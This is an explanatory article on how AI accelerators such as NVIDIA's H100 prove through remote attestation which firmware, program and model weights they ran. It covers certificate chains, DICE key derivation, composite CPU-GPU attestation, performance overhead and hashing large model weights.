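# Proving what code ran on an AI chip: remote attestation and post-quantum signatures

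## What does it mean for a chip to prove what it ran?

In remote attestation, a device sends signed evidence of its identity and state to a distant party, who checks it. The idea is older than the current AI industry. Companies use it, for example, to keep laptops with vulnerable software off their networks. Makers of AI accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) that train and run large neural networks, now build it into their products. It lets someone without physical access to a chip find out which chip it is, which firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) it started with and, in more ambitious versions, which AI model it ran.

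Suppose a hospital pays a cloud company to run a language model, M, on an accelerator in a distant data centre. The hospital sends text and gets text back. A government inspector would be in much the same position if they wanted to know whether that accelerator ran M and no other program. The company has a motive to cheat, because smaller models cost less to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that bills for a model with 405 billion parameters but serves one with 70 billion, or serves the large model with its numbers rounded to save memory.

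Customers can look for such swaps in the text they receive, with mixed success. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints (the addresses where customers' software sends requests) from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Of these, 45.83% failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. On a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues say a fingerprint match supports a claim about the model but doesn't prove it.

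Better statistical tests catch some substitutions but miss others. The audit in *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, takes 200 answers and scores how surprising each would be if the advertised model had written it. When one answer in ten came from a substitute, the audit caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never caught the swap. The audit also needs a copy of M's weights, which customers of a closed model don't have, whereas attestation gets its evidence from the chip.

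### The parts of a proof

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit gives an unrelated hash. With a sound function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the weights of M hash to 7c3e, a copy with one altered weight might hash to e05b. (These values are invented, and real hashes are typically 64 or more such digits long.) A measurement is a hash of firmware, software, settings or data that a device records before or while loading them. The reference value is the measurement that a checker expects from a known good version.

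A signer creates digital signatures with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Only the private key can produce valid signatures. If a chip signs the message "workload 7c3e", the cloud company cannot change it to "workload e05b" without making the signature invalid. The private key a chip uses to sign these messages is called its attestation key.

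Anyone can generate a key pair, though, so the hospital needs a reason to believe that this pair belongs to a real accelerator. A certificate, which is a signed statement about who or what owns a public key, can provide one. Certificates can also form a chain. The manufacturer's root key might sign the key for a product line, which signs the key of an individual chip. The hospital can then check any chip in the line while storing only the root public key.

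A signed message can also be old. To rule that out, the checker sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and the chip includes it in what it signs. If the hospital sends 91d4 at noon and gets 91d4 back under a valid signature, the chip must have signed after noon. The nonce shows only that the signature is recent, because the measurements signed with it may have been taken when the machine started, weeks earlier.

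The hardware root of trust is the part of a chip, with fixed code and a secret key, that takes the first measurement. Nothing beneath it can measure it, and every later check depends on it. For example, boot code fixed in read-only memory at the factory can hash the firmware before the firmware starts, so altered firmware has no chance to report a false hash. The firmware can then hash the next program before starting it, and so on.

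The last part is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists isolation and remote attestation as its two main properties. Attestation needs isolation because a measurement is taken at loading, and only isolation keeps it accurate afterwards. With a working TEE, an administrator who controls the whole operating system still cannot replace the weights of M in memory once the chip has measured them.

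### Who sends what to whom

In January 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a common vocabulary for remote attestation. The document, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines roles and messages and leaves the file formats to others.

The attester is the device that produces evidence, which consists of measurements and other claims about the device's state. The verifier checks the evidence and issues a verdict, called the attestation result. The relying party acts on that result. Here, it is the hospital's software, which decides whether to send patient records. One machine can hold several roles, and the hospital may well run its own verifier.

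The verifier also needs reference values, which are the measurements it should expect, and endorsements. An endorsement is a signed statement, usually from the manufacturer, that a device can measure and sign properly. The certificate for a chip's attestation key is one example. A device produces no evidence about its own root of trust, so the verifier relies on an endorsement instead. Attestation therefore cannot remove the hospital's need to trust the manufacturer.

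Evidence can reach a verifier in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows that result to relying parties. The result is convenient to reuse, but it can become outdated. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and waits for the answer. This allows a fresh check every time, but it requires another round of messages and may expose the device's details to every relying party.

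Both orders are in commercial use for AI. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a service that runs the company's models inside TEEs. On AMD processors, the customer's program sends a nonce, checks the processor's evidence itself, and uses NVIDIA's verification service for the GPU. On Intel processors, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes, and the customer's program checks the token.

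### A toy exchange

Here is the hospital's case from nonce to verdict, with the hospital as both verifier and relying party.

1. The hospital draws the nonce 91d4 and sends it to the accelerator.
2. The accelerator retrieves two measurements from its last start: f1a0 for the firmware and 7c3e for the workload, here the serving program, its settings and the weights of M.
3. It puts f1a0, 7c3e and 91d4 into one message, the attestation report, signs it with its attestation key and returns it with its certificates.
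4. The hospital follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's root key and checks the signature on the report.
5. It compares the nonces: 91d4 went out and 91d4 came back.
6. It compares f1a0 with the manufacturer's reference value for the firmware, and 7c3e with the value that M's publisher gave for the workload. Both match, so the verdict is "accept" and the hospital sends its records.

Each part blocks a particular cheat, which becomes possible again once that part is missing.

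| Part left out | What the cloud company can do |
|---|---|
| Hash | Swap the weights and keep the same file name and version number, since the report now has nothing tied to the contents |
| Signature | Type f1a0, 7c3e and 91d4 into a message itself, with no accelerator involved |
| Certificate chain | Generate a key on a laptop and sign the same three values with it |
| Nonce | Save a true report on Monday, load a cheaper model on Tuesday and send Monday's report again |
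| Hardware root of trust | Install altered firmware that reports f1a0 as its own hash |
| TEE | Let the chip measure M, then overwrite M in memory while the report still shows 7c3e |
| Reference value | Load any model it likes, since the hospital cannot tell whether 7c3e is M |

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tried some simple cheats on a working system. They ran a guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's answers, inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud. Changing a line of the guardrail's code produced the wrong measurement in 10 of 10 trials. Changing a random byte of the report invalidated its signature in 100 of 100 trials, and altering the agent's answer made it fail to match a hash in the report, also in 100 of 100. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took about 5. These are easy tests because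 they check the measurement, signature and hash without attacking the hardware or its keys. The agent's language model ran on an outside service, so the report covered the guardrail program but not the model.

Even after the hospital in the toy exchange has checked a chip, the cloud company still carries the messages and could pass the records to another machine. Cohere's design addresses this by having the TEE generate an encryption key pair and put the public key in the signed evidence. The customer encrypts data with that key, and only the attested environment can decrypt it.

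### Four claims of rising strength

People say that a chip "proves what it ran" when they mean quite different things. It helps to separate four claims:

1. This is a genuine chip.
2. It booted this firmware.
3. It loaded this workload.
4. It produced this output with that workload.

The signature, the certificates and the nonce support claim 1. Claim 2 also requires firmware measurements and reference values to compare them with. NVIDIA describes its GPU attestation in similar terms, as cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. A customer could have both assurances even if the GPU is running the wrong model.

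Claim 3 requires something to measure the program and, if the question is about M in particular, the weights too. In Cohere's service, the evidence covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel and the inference program, as well as the GPU's firmware and driver. Even with a full set of measurements, claim 3 covers only what the machine loaded. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary attestation certifies the installed software but guarantees nothing about what the device computes afterwards. It lists the ways an output can still be false: someone could have made it up without running the program, run the program on another device, run it on the right device with another model, stopped it halfway, or run different code.

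Claim 4 therefore needs what Kiri and colleagues call proof of execution. The root of trust produces evidence only if the program ran to completion after the verifier's challenge arrived, and the evidence covers the challenge, the program, its input and its output. Their prototype added an encouragingly small 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) to each run, but it ran on a microcontroller board, which is very different from a rack of GPUs, and they excluded physical attacks.

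Jin and colleagues achieve a similar result with a simpler method. Their program hashes the user's input x together with the response r, and the TEE signs that value, d = Hash(x, r), in the same report as the program's measurement. The TEE does not check how d was computed and would sign any value the program gave it. A verifier can believe that d describes a real run only because the program's code is public, its measurement matches, and anyone can check in the code that it computes d from the actual input and response. With this method, claim 4 follows from claim 3 and a careful reading of the program.

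How much of this proof a checker needs depends on whether the checker received the output directly. An encrypted connection to an attested TEE is probably enough for the hospital, which knows what output came back over that connection. An inspector who had no access to the connection needs a record that ties the output to the workload and can be checked later, and the signed hash provides one.

### Refusing bad code and reporting it

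Attestation builds on measured boot, in which each stage of startup records the hash of the next piece of code and then runs that code regardless. Attestation is easy to confuse with secure boot, which many of the same chips also have. Under secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next piece of code and refuses to run it if the check fails. Slim Bootloader's *Boot Guard* says that measured boot does not halt on an error because the checking comes after the whole system has started. Measured boot was formerly called authenticated boot, and Trusted Computing Platforms' *Secure Boot and Authenticated Boot Processes* explains that the machine may end up in any state, so long as it records that state and can report it.

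Secure boot enforces a rule already built into the machine, and a distant party learns nothing from it directly. If the cloud company swaps M for a smaller model, secure boot usually won't block the swap, because its checks tend to stop at the operating system and the smaller model is legitimate software anyway. An attestation report that covers the weights would contain e05b instead of 7c3e. The report wouldn't stop the smaller model from running, but the hospital could see the mismatch and withhold its records.

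### Who wants the proof

Cloud customers may need more than a provider's word. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many AI providers, reported in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that security researchers had found signs that certain providers were not upholding their data policies. OpenRouter dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints, some as a precaution, from its list of those that keep no customer data. Claim 3 would help here if the customer can also inspect the program and see that it stores nothing.

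Model owners also want proof of what somebody else's machine is running before they let their weights onto it. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the owner confirms that it authorised the workload requesting the weights. The owner usually sends the weights encrypted and releases the key only after attestation succeeds. Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) covers the company OPAQUE's attempt to standardise such rules, though OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips.

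Auditors may need to check a model they are not allowed to see. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers a funding body that scores applications with a secret model, and uses attestation to show that the system started with the approved software in a genuine TEE. That amounts to claims 1 to 3. According to the paper, their strength depends on the TEE, up-to-date reference values and trust in the hardware vendor.

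Governments would like to verify what AI companies report to them, and perhaps one day what other governments report under a treaty. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI models in use, calls for claim 4, that a third party can confirm that a specific model in a specific TEE produced a given output. It rates this as achievable within two or three years if a regulator required it, because cloud companies already sell the underlying TEEs. It also found that Google's and Amazon's main services for running AI models did not offer customers TEE-protected inference, and that OpenAI and Anthropic did not document any.

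## How does an AI accelerator produce an attestation report?

In the hospital's exchange, the accelerator retrieved two measurements and signed them. A real GPU must first start its internal processors from trusted code, block access from the computer it is plugged into, and derive a key to sign with. NVIDIA's H100 is a good example because it was the first commercial GPU with a confidential-computing mode, which turns the GPU into a TEE, and outside researchers have examined it closely.

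NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, the program through which an operating system controls the GPU. The firmware on the chip and much of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, are closed. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed the GPU's confidential computing system from what they could observe. They added logging to the open driver and put a modified encryption library underneath the closed CUDA software to see which keys it used. They also read the GPU's registers and the shared memory from the host, as a dishonest operator might. For the parts they couldn't observe, they relied on NVIDIA's patents and talks.

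### Starting the chip

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each H100's fuses, which nobody can rewrite afterwards. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for each key.

When the power comes on, several small processors on the GPU start in turn, and each one checks NVIDIA's signature on the next one's firmware:

1. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts from fixed boot code, which checks the FSP's firmware. Some boards have a separate security chip that checks it too.
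2. The driver sends the FSP the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU and takes the driver's commands. The FSP checks the first piece of this firmware and starts it, and that piece checks and loads the rest.
3. The GSP starts SEC2, a security processor that decrypts and verifies incoming data and wipes memory between users.

The last step happens entirely inside the chip. Gu and colleagues speculated that the GSP also checks a signature on SEC2's firmware, and they couldn't find out how NVIDIA updates that firmware.

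This sequence is called secure boot. The hospital still needs a report because old firmware with known vulnerabilities still carries NVIDIA's signature, and someone who controls the host can change the GPU's security settings.

In confidential mode, the GPU then blocks the host from its control registers and memory, which the host can normally reach through PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all 16 megabytes of the register window, four bytes at a time, on one H100 in normal mode and another in confidential mode. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned non-zero values. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned non-zero values. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of the GPU's registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether those 1,042 are harmless. The researchers asked NVIDIA to explain them.

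The host also loses access to the compute protected region, which can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory. Code and data are stored there unencrypted, protected only by access controls. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package and probe the memory inside, because NVIDIA considers this highly impractical.

### The SPDM handshake

If the host can't be trusted, the driver must authenticate the GPU and communicate with it privately. To do this, the driver uses SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol that lets a device prove its identity, report measurements and set up an encrypted session. The driver sends requests to the GSP, which responds.

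The SPDM commands that NVIDIA's network devices accept show roughly how such an exchange works (NVIDIA, 2025). The requester and the device agree on a protocol version, compare capabilities and choose algorithms. The requester then fetches the device's certificates, sends it a challenge and requests its measurements. On the H100, the driver and the GSP also establish a shared secret before the GSP's main firmware starts.

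The two sides derive 44 keys from that secret: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the engines that copy data. Everything sent between the CPU and the protected region goes through a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can read, so the sender encrypts the data first and the receiver decrypts it after taking it out. Both sides count the messages, so an old message fails its integrity check if the host resends it.

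### What the GPU signs

A program that wants to check the GPU sends a nonce through the driver and gets back a report with these contents:

- the nonce
- 64 measurement records, each with a hash of some piece of firmware or configuration
- a block that identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the graphics card
- a signature made with the attestation key.

NVIDIA chose to measure only the settings that matter most for security, because hashing every register and all of the GPU's memory would be impractical.

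A chain of five certificates connects the signature to NVIDIA. The lowest is for the attestation key and is signed by the device identity key. The next is for the device, followed by those for the provisioner (the NVIDIA authority that certifies individual chips), the GPU model and NVIDIA's root. The GPU supplies the lowest two and the driver supplies the rest. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a tampered driver could otherwise supply a fake root and a fake chain beneath it.

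NVIDIA specifies that its network devices sign with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme, using the P-384 curve, and hash measurements with SHA-384. It specifies the same algorithms for the roots of trust in its switch systems. The GPU's identity key is also an elliptic-curve key, and it very probably uses the same curve and hash.

It's hard to establish which processor signs the report, because the sources differ. NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 as the signer and the only processor that can read the identity key. In a 2023 talk, NVIDIA said the FSP signs. The device identity certificate belongs to the GSP's boot code, and a user on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, understood the driver to request signed measurements from the GSP. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a later version of the H100 study, Gu, Valdez and colleagues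 (2026) suggest that NVIDIA moved the work between processors as its design evolved. They argue that the choice between SEC2 and the FSP makes no difference to security, because both are inside the trusted boundary. That seems fair for someone who only wants to read a report, but anyone judging how hard the key would be to steal needs to know which processor's firmware can use it.

### Why changed firmware gets a different key

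The chip signs reports with an attestation key, not directly with its fused identity key. According to Gu and colleagues, the chip derives the attestation key during startup, using measurements it has just taken. This is the idea behind DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a method of deriving a device's keys layer by layer from a chip secret and the measurement of each boot stage.

The H100's firmware is closed, so a better place to see the method is Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that companies can build into their own chips. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies its boot code in full. The derivation depends on a one-way function, here called mix, that combines a secret with other data. Anyone who has both inputs can compute the result, but nobody can work back from the result to the secret. Leaving out some fixed text labels, a cold start goes like this:

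1. The hardware unscrambles two values from the fuses: U, a 512-bit secret from the chip's manufacturer, and F, a 256-bit random value that the chip's owner programmed. It then clears the registers that held them.
2. The boot code computes C₀ = mix(U, label) and erases U. From C₀ it makes a key pair that represents the manufacturer's identity for the chip.
3. It computes C₁ = mix(C₀, F), which overwrites C₀, and makes a second key pair from C₁. The manufacturer-layer key signs a certificate for this new key, and the boot code erases the old private key.
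4. It checks the signatures on the firmware and builds up a measurement, P. Each new value v changes P to Hash(P, v). The values include the hash of the first replaceable code, the firmware's security version, the public keys that signed it and whether debugging is on.
5. It computes C₂ = mix(C₁, P), which overwrites C₁, and makes a third key pair. The key from step 3 signs a certificate for it, and the boot code erases that private key too. Only then does the firmware start.

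Suppose the correct firmware hashes to f1a0, and someone changes one byte so that it hashes to c20e. This changes P, which changes C₂ and therefore the key pair. The altered firmware can't calculate the original firmware's private key, because that requires C₁, which is no longer available when the firmware runs. Anything the altered firmware signs with its own key will fail verification under the original firmware's public key.

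Altered firmware should already fail the signature check in step 4, so the new key is more useful when the manufacturer signed firmware and later discovered a vulnerability in it. An attacker who exploits the vulnerability to extract that version's key still can't sign as the repaired version, which has a different key on the same chip.

A key that changes with every update is awkward for stored data, which the new firmware might be unable to decrypt. Caliptra therefore also keeps a ladder of storage keys. The key for security version 6 comes from the key for version 7 through a one-way function, so version 7 can recover the older key but version 6 can't obtain the newer one. (Caliptra 2.1 also derives a post-quantum key pair in each of the three layers.)

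NVIDIA's verification software checks for a similar connection between key and firmware on its GPUs. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes a check that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report.

### Weaknesses in the H100

Gu and colleagues mostly found leaks in the traffic between the driver and the GPU. They didn't forge a report or extract a key.

The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GSP, but not the queue headers or the table of addresses that shows where the queues are. An attacker on the host can find that table, even in a very large memory, because its first entry is its own address. The attacker checks the start of each 4,096-byte page until one contains the page's own address. The headers then show when commands arrive and how long they are, and the attacker can often infer the type of longer commands.

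An observer can also learn a little about a transfer's size from how long it takes. Among 4,394 transfers between the CPU and the GSP, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. The researchers recommend encrypting the headers and making the commands run in constant time.

The finding closest to an integrity problem involves SEC2, which can decrypt but not encrypt. Its "finished" signals to the driver therefore cross the shared memory unprotected, and a host could alter them. The host could not alter the commands themselves, because the driver authenticates those with a key that the host doesn't have. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA. None of the findings seriously weakens the evidence of what ran, but the study could test only the parts of the system that its authors could reach. For example, there are still only educated guesses about how the closed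 CUDA software protects the launch of a program on the GPU.

### Checking the report

NVIDIA runs three services for people who receive these reports. The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service supplies signed files of reference values, one for each version of the driver and the VBIOS. A revocation service reports whether NVIDIA has withdrawn a certificate. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) does the whole check and returns a signed token with the result.

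The verifier follows the same order as in the toy exchange, but also checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. To get the reference values, it reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, downloads the two matching manifests and checks their signatures. If every check passes, the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state and start work.

The token lists the outcome of each step. These are the fields that a hospital or an inspector would probably care about most:

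| Check | What a good result means |
|---|---|
| Nonce match | The report answers this request and is not an old one |
| Report signature | The attestation key signed these contents |
| Certificate status | The certificates are valid, and NVIDIA has not revoked them |
| Measurement result | The measurements match the manifests |
| Secure boot | Secure boot is on |
| Debug status | Debugging facilities are off |

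None of the fields identifies the model or program on the GPU.

Intel (2026) published a sample token for two GPUs of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation. In it, the certificate chain behind the GPU's report expires on 31 December 9999, while the certificates behind the manifests expire in late 2027. A GPU's identity effectively never expires, so NVIDIA has to revoke the certificate if something goes wrong. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that users stop using a device with a revoked certificate and get a replacement.

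Customers can also run the checks themselves. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* ranks the company's own cloud service above this option. The service has some protection because it runs inside an attested enclave, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction*. But customers who use it rely on NVIDIA to judge its own products, and the company collects the IP address and unique identity of every GPU it checks.

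Local verification only partly removes this dependence on NVIDIA. Intel's local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs still needs NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data. It mainly helps when NVIDIA's verification service is slow or offline. A government that wanted to check GPUs without NVIDIA's cooperation would need its own source of reference values and would still depend on the certificates NVIDIA issued at the factory.

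### Why the GPU needs a CPU beside it

A GPU runs commands from its driver, which runs on the CPU. If the cloud company controlled the driver, the GPU could produce a valid report about its firmware and then run any model the company chose. The hospital's records would also pass through the host's memory on the way to the GPU.

The H100's confidential mode therefore works only with a confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual machine run inside the CPU's TEE. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts the machine's memory with a key the host doesn't have, and it can attest to the software the machine started with. The driver and the serving program run inside the virtual machine, and the GPU's verifier can too.

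The hospital now needs evidence from both chips, and checking them as one system is called composite attestation. Intel describes how its Trust Authority service does this:

1. A client program in the virtual machine collects a TDX quote, which is the CPU's signed evidence, and the GPU's report.
2. It sends both to Intel, which checks the quote and forwards the GPU's report to NRAS.
3. NRAS returns its own signed token, and Intel checks the certificate behind it.
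4. Intel issues one token with a section for the CPU and a section for the GPU.

A single request can cover up to eight GPUs. If NRAS is down, Intel issues no token, and if NRAS is slow, the nonce may expire before the response arrives.

Intel's service receives independent evidence from the CPU and the GPU, so two good results in one token don't prove that the chips are in the same machine. The link between them has to come from the software in the virtual machine, which opened the SPDM session with the GPU and requested its report. If the CPU's evidence shows that this is the expected software, the verifier has good reason to think the two chips are in the same machine. The verifier can therefore trust the GPU's evidence only as far as it trusts the CPU's. Gu and colleagues likewise conclude that an attacker who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, and they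 cite a dozen papers on flaws in AMD's and Intel's systems.

### Blackwell, Rubin and the cost

Large models need several GPUs, but when Gu and colleagues tested the H100 in 2025, its confidential mode supported only one GPU per virtual machine. They expected traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, to stay unencrypted even once the mode supported more. Blackwell, the generation after the H100, encrypts NVLink traffic.

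NVIDIA also planned for Blackwell GPUs to read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly, without the staging buffer. The CPU has to support this too, through Intel's TDX Connect or AMD's SEV-TIO. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that data on a Blackwell server still passed through staging buffers in shared memory.

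The two authors, from Confidential.ai, measured what the protection costs. They ran the same work on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential mode on and then off:

| Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, well-configured software | Under 1% |
| One GPU, standard software | About 35–39% |
| Large model on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Large model on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
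| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The big slowdowns on a single GPU come mainly from submitting work and waiting for data to be copied, rather than from the speed of encryption. Each submission from the driver to the GPU takes 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, up from 3.45. One popular serving program made about 185 submissions for each step of text generation, which added 2.28 milliseconds per step and cut its output from 1,772 tokens a second to 1,179. Bundling the submissions removes most of this added time. Standard software also tends to copy each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one, but confidential mode forces the GPU to wait for the copy. Asad and Grunseid removed that delay with software patches.

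With several GPUs, some of the slowdown is harder to avoid, because encryption reduces the speed at which GPUs exchange data in joint operations by about 10%. The effect on the whole job depends on how much data they exchange. On eight GPUs, throughput fell by about 14% for 256-token answers but only about 1% for 2,048-token answers.

These figures come from a single server and exclude the time attestation itself takes. Still, overhead would be a fairly weak reason for an AI company to refuse attestation for inference, and a somewhat better one for training.

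With the Rubin generation, which follows Blackwell, more of the parts around the GPU can attest to their own firmware. NVIDIA lists the NVLink 6 switch chip, the ConnectX-9 network adapter and some older network adapters among the devices that do this over SPDM.

### Doing without the CPU's protection

Anyone who uses a confidential virtual machine has to trust the CPU's maker and a whole operating system. In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), from Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich, tried to remove the need to trust either. They modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator so that the accelerator is the only hardware users have to trust. They knew of only two earlier designs that removed the host completely from the trusted parts, one for programmable chips and one for Graphcore's AI processor.

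In Ascend-CC, the model's owner and the customer each agree on a key with the accelerator. The accelerator derives its session keys from its firmware measurement and a secret fused into the chip. The owner and customer encrypt the model and data before the host sees them. When the host sends the command to run, the accelerator first cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory. It then checks the job, decrypts the model and data, runs the model and encrypts the answer before the host can access it.

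The check is needed because the host still prepares the list of operations and could add one that copies the weights out, or point a legitimate step at the wrong code. The model's owner computes an authentication code over the model's programs in their proper order. The host chooses where in memory to load the programs and sends those addresses to the customer. The customer returns authentication codes for the addresses and for the owner's code, and the accelerator recomputes all the authentication codes and stops if any differ. NVIDIA's report covers the GPU's firmware and settings but not the list of operations.

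The slowdown was 0.91% for a model with 125 million parameters and 0.028% for one with 8 billion. But these were small models on a single accelerator, and the design is a research prototype. It also mostly shifts trust to the accelerator's firmware, which now has to manage the memory, check the jobs and do the encryption. Dhar and colleagues treat the cloud company as an attacker, yet they assume that it provides the public-key infrastructure customers use to authenticate the accelerator. A real deployment would need the manufacturer, or someone else the customer trusts, to vouch for the accelerator's keys.

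## Can the report identify the model and the program?

A GPU's report can't identify the model or the program on its own, because it covers only firmware and settings. COCOON is a network that pays GPU owners to run models, and its *GPU Confidential Computing* lists model integrity among the things that GPU attestation does not prove. The missing evidence has to come from the confidential virtual machine on the CPU.

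### What the CPU can measure

When a virtual machine starts under Intel TDX, the CPU hashes the machine's initial contents into a register called MRTD. Four more registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, record what the machine loads later. Software can change these runtime registers only by extending them, which replaces a register's value R with Hash(R, v), where v is the hash of the new item. (Caliptra chains its firmware measurements in the same way.) The final value depends on every item and their order, so the verifier also needs a log of the items to recompute the chain and check that the result matches the register's value.

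These registers can cover the operating system's kernel, the GPU driver and the serving program. The serving program often comes as a container, a package that includes the libraries it needs. The container's digest is a hash of that package. If the measured image accepts only a container with one specific digest, the image's measurement also identifies the program.

Model weights are harder to verify than the program. According to COCOON, models are too large to include in TDX's measurements, and the server normally loads them from disk after the machine has started. The program's hash doesn't show which weights the program loaded either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that can run many models without modification. With such a loader, two machines could have identical program measurements while one runs M and the other runs a cheaper substitute.

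One solution is to put the expected hash of the weights into the measured settings, along with code that enforces it. Tinfoil (2026), which runs AI models inside TEEs, does this with dm-verity, a feature of the Linux kernel. The publisher splits the weights into small blocks and hashes each block, then hashes groups of those hashes, and so on up to a single root hash, forming a Merkle tree. Whenever the server reads a block, the kernel hashes it and checks the result against the tree up to the root, and the read fails if any hash differs. With dm-verity's usual settings, a 400-gigabyte model has about 98 million blocks but only four levels of hashes above them.

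Alternatively, the measured server can hash whatever weights it loads and put the hash in the report data, a 64-byte field that TDX reserves in each report for software to fill. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes this for secret weights behind an open-source server. As in Jin and colleagues' system, the verifier trusts the hash because it can check the code that produced it. In Tinfoil's method, dm-verity blocks the wrong weights, much as secure boot blocks the wrong software, while the hashing server runs them and reports their hash, as measured boot does for software.

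### From the weights file to a signed answer

In the toy exchange, the program and the weights shared a single hash, 7c3e. Here 7c3e is the root hash of M's weights alone, and the virtual machine image has its own hash, 2b6f. The table traces the weights from M's publisher to an answer the hospital can check.

| Step | What happens | What the hospital assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M's publisher packs the weights into a read-only volume and publishes the root hash, 7c3e | The publisher hashed the right model, and nobody can make another file with the same hash |
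| 2 | The cloud company builds an image from public source code, with 7c3e in its settings. The image hashes to 2b6f | The code is sound, and the image really comes from it |
| 3 | The CPU measures the image and starts it | The CPU measures correctly and keeps the company out of the virtual machine |
| 4 | The virtual machine checks the GPU's report and opens an encrypted session | The GPU's firmware and keys are sound |
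| 5 | The kernel checks each block of weights against 7c3e, and the driver copies the weights to the GPU | No bug lets anyone change the weights after the check |
| 6 | The serving program generates a key pair | The private key never leaves the virtual machine |
| 7 | The hospital sends a nonce and gets a report with 2b6f, the nonce and a hash of the new public key | Nobody has stolen an attestation key |
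| 8 | The program runs M on the prompt, then signs a hash of 7c3e, the prompt, the settings and the answer | The program signs only what M produced |

The hospital infers from 2b6f that M produced the answer. COCOON's clients have to infer even more, because the certificate they receive doesn't include the result of the GPU check. The virtual machine runs that check during startup and refuses to start if it fails, so clients rely on the measured image containing the check.

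The signing key in step 6 saves time because an ordinary signature is much faster than requesting a fresh report for every answer, as Jin and colleagues did. The hospital can check one report and then accept many answers signed with the attested key. Each signed message should include a nonce or a request number, or the company could return an old answer to a repeated question.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at startup and reuses that hash, then signs hashes of each run's inputs and outputs. A checker can recompute those hashes only for data it can see. If the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) is hidden, the checker compares the signed value with a commitment, such as a hash, which the design assumes the owner has published.

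### Hashing several hundred gigabytes

In *PAL\*M* (2026), Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues built a system that attests to operations on models and data. Their server took about 27 seconds to hash a 15-gigabyte Llama model with 8 billion parameters. At that speed, a 400-gigabyte model would take 12 minutes. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), Spoczynski and Melara similarly estimate that CPUs would take several minutes to hash 100 gigabytes and tens of minutes to hash a terabyte.

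A 12-minute delay at startup is acceptable for a server that runs for weeks, but it matters more to a company that adds machines whenever demand rises or switches between thousands of fine-tuned models. The delay arises partly because a standard hash function works through a file in order, so extra processor cores don't help. With a Merkle tree, many cores can hash different blocks at once. Dm-verity also spreads the work out while the model loads, because the publisher has already built the tree and the kernel checks blocks as they arrive.

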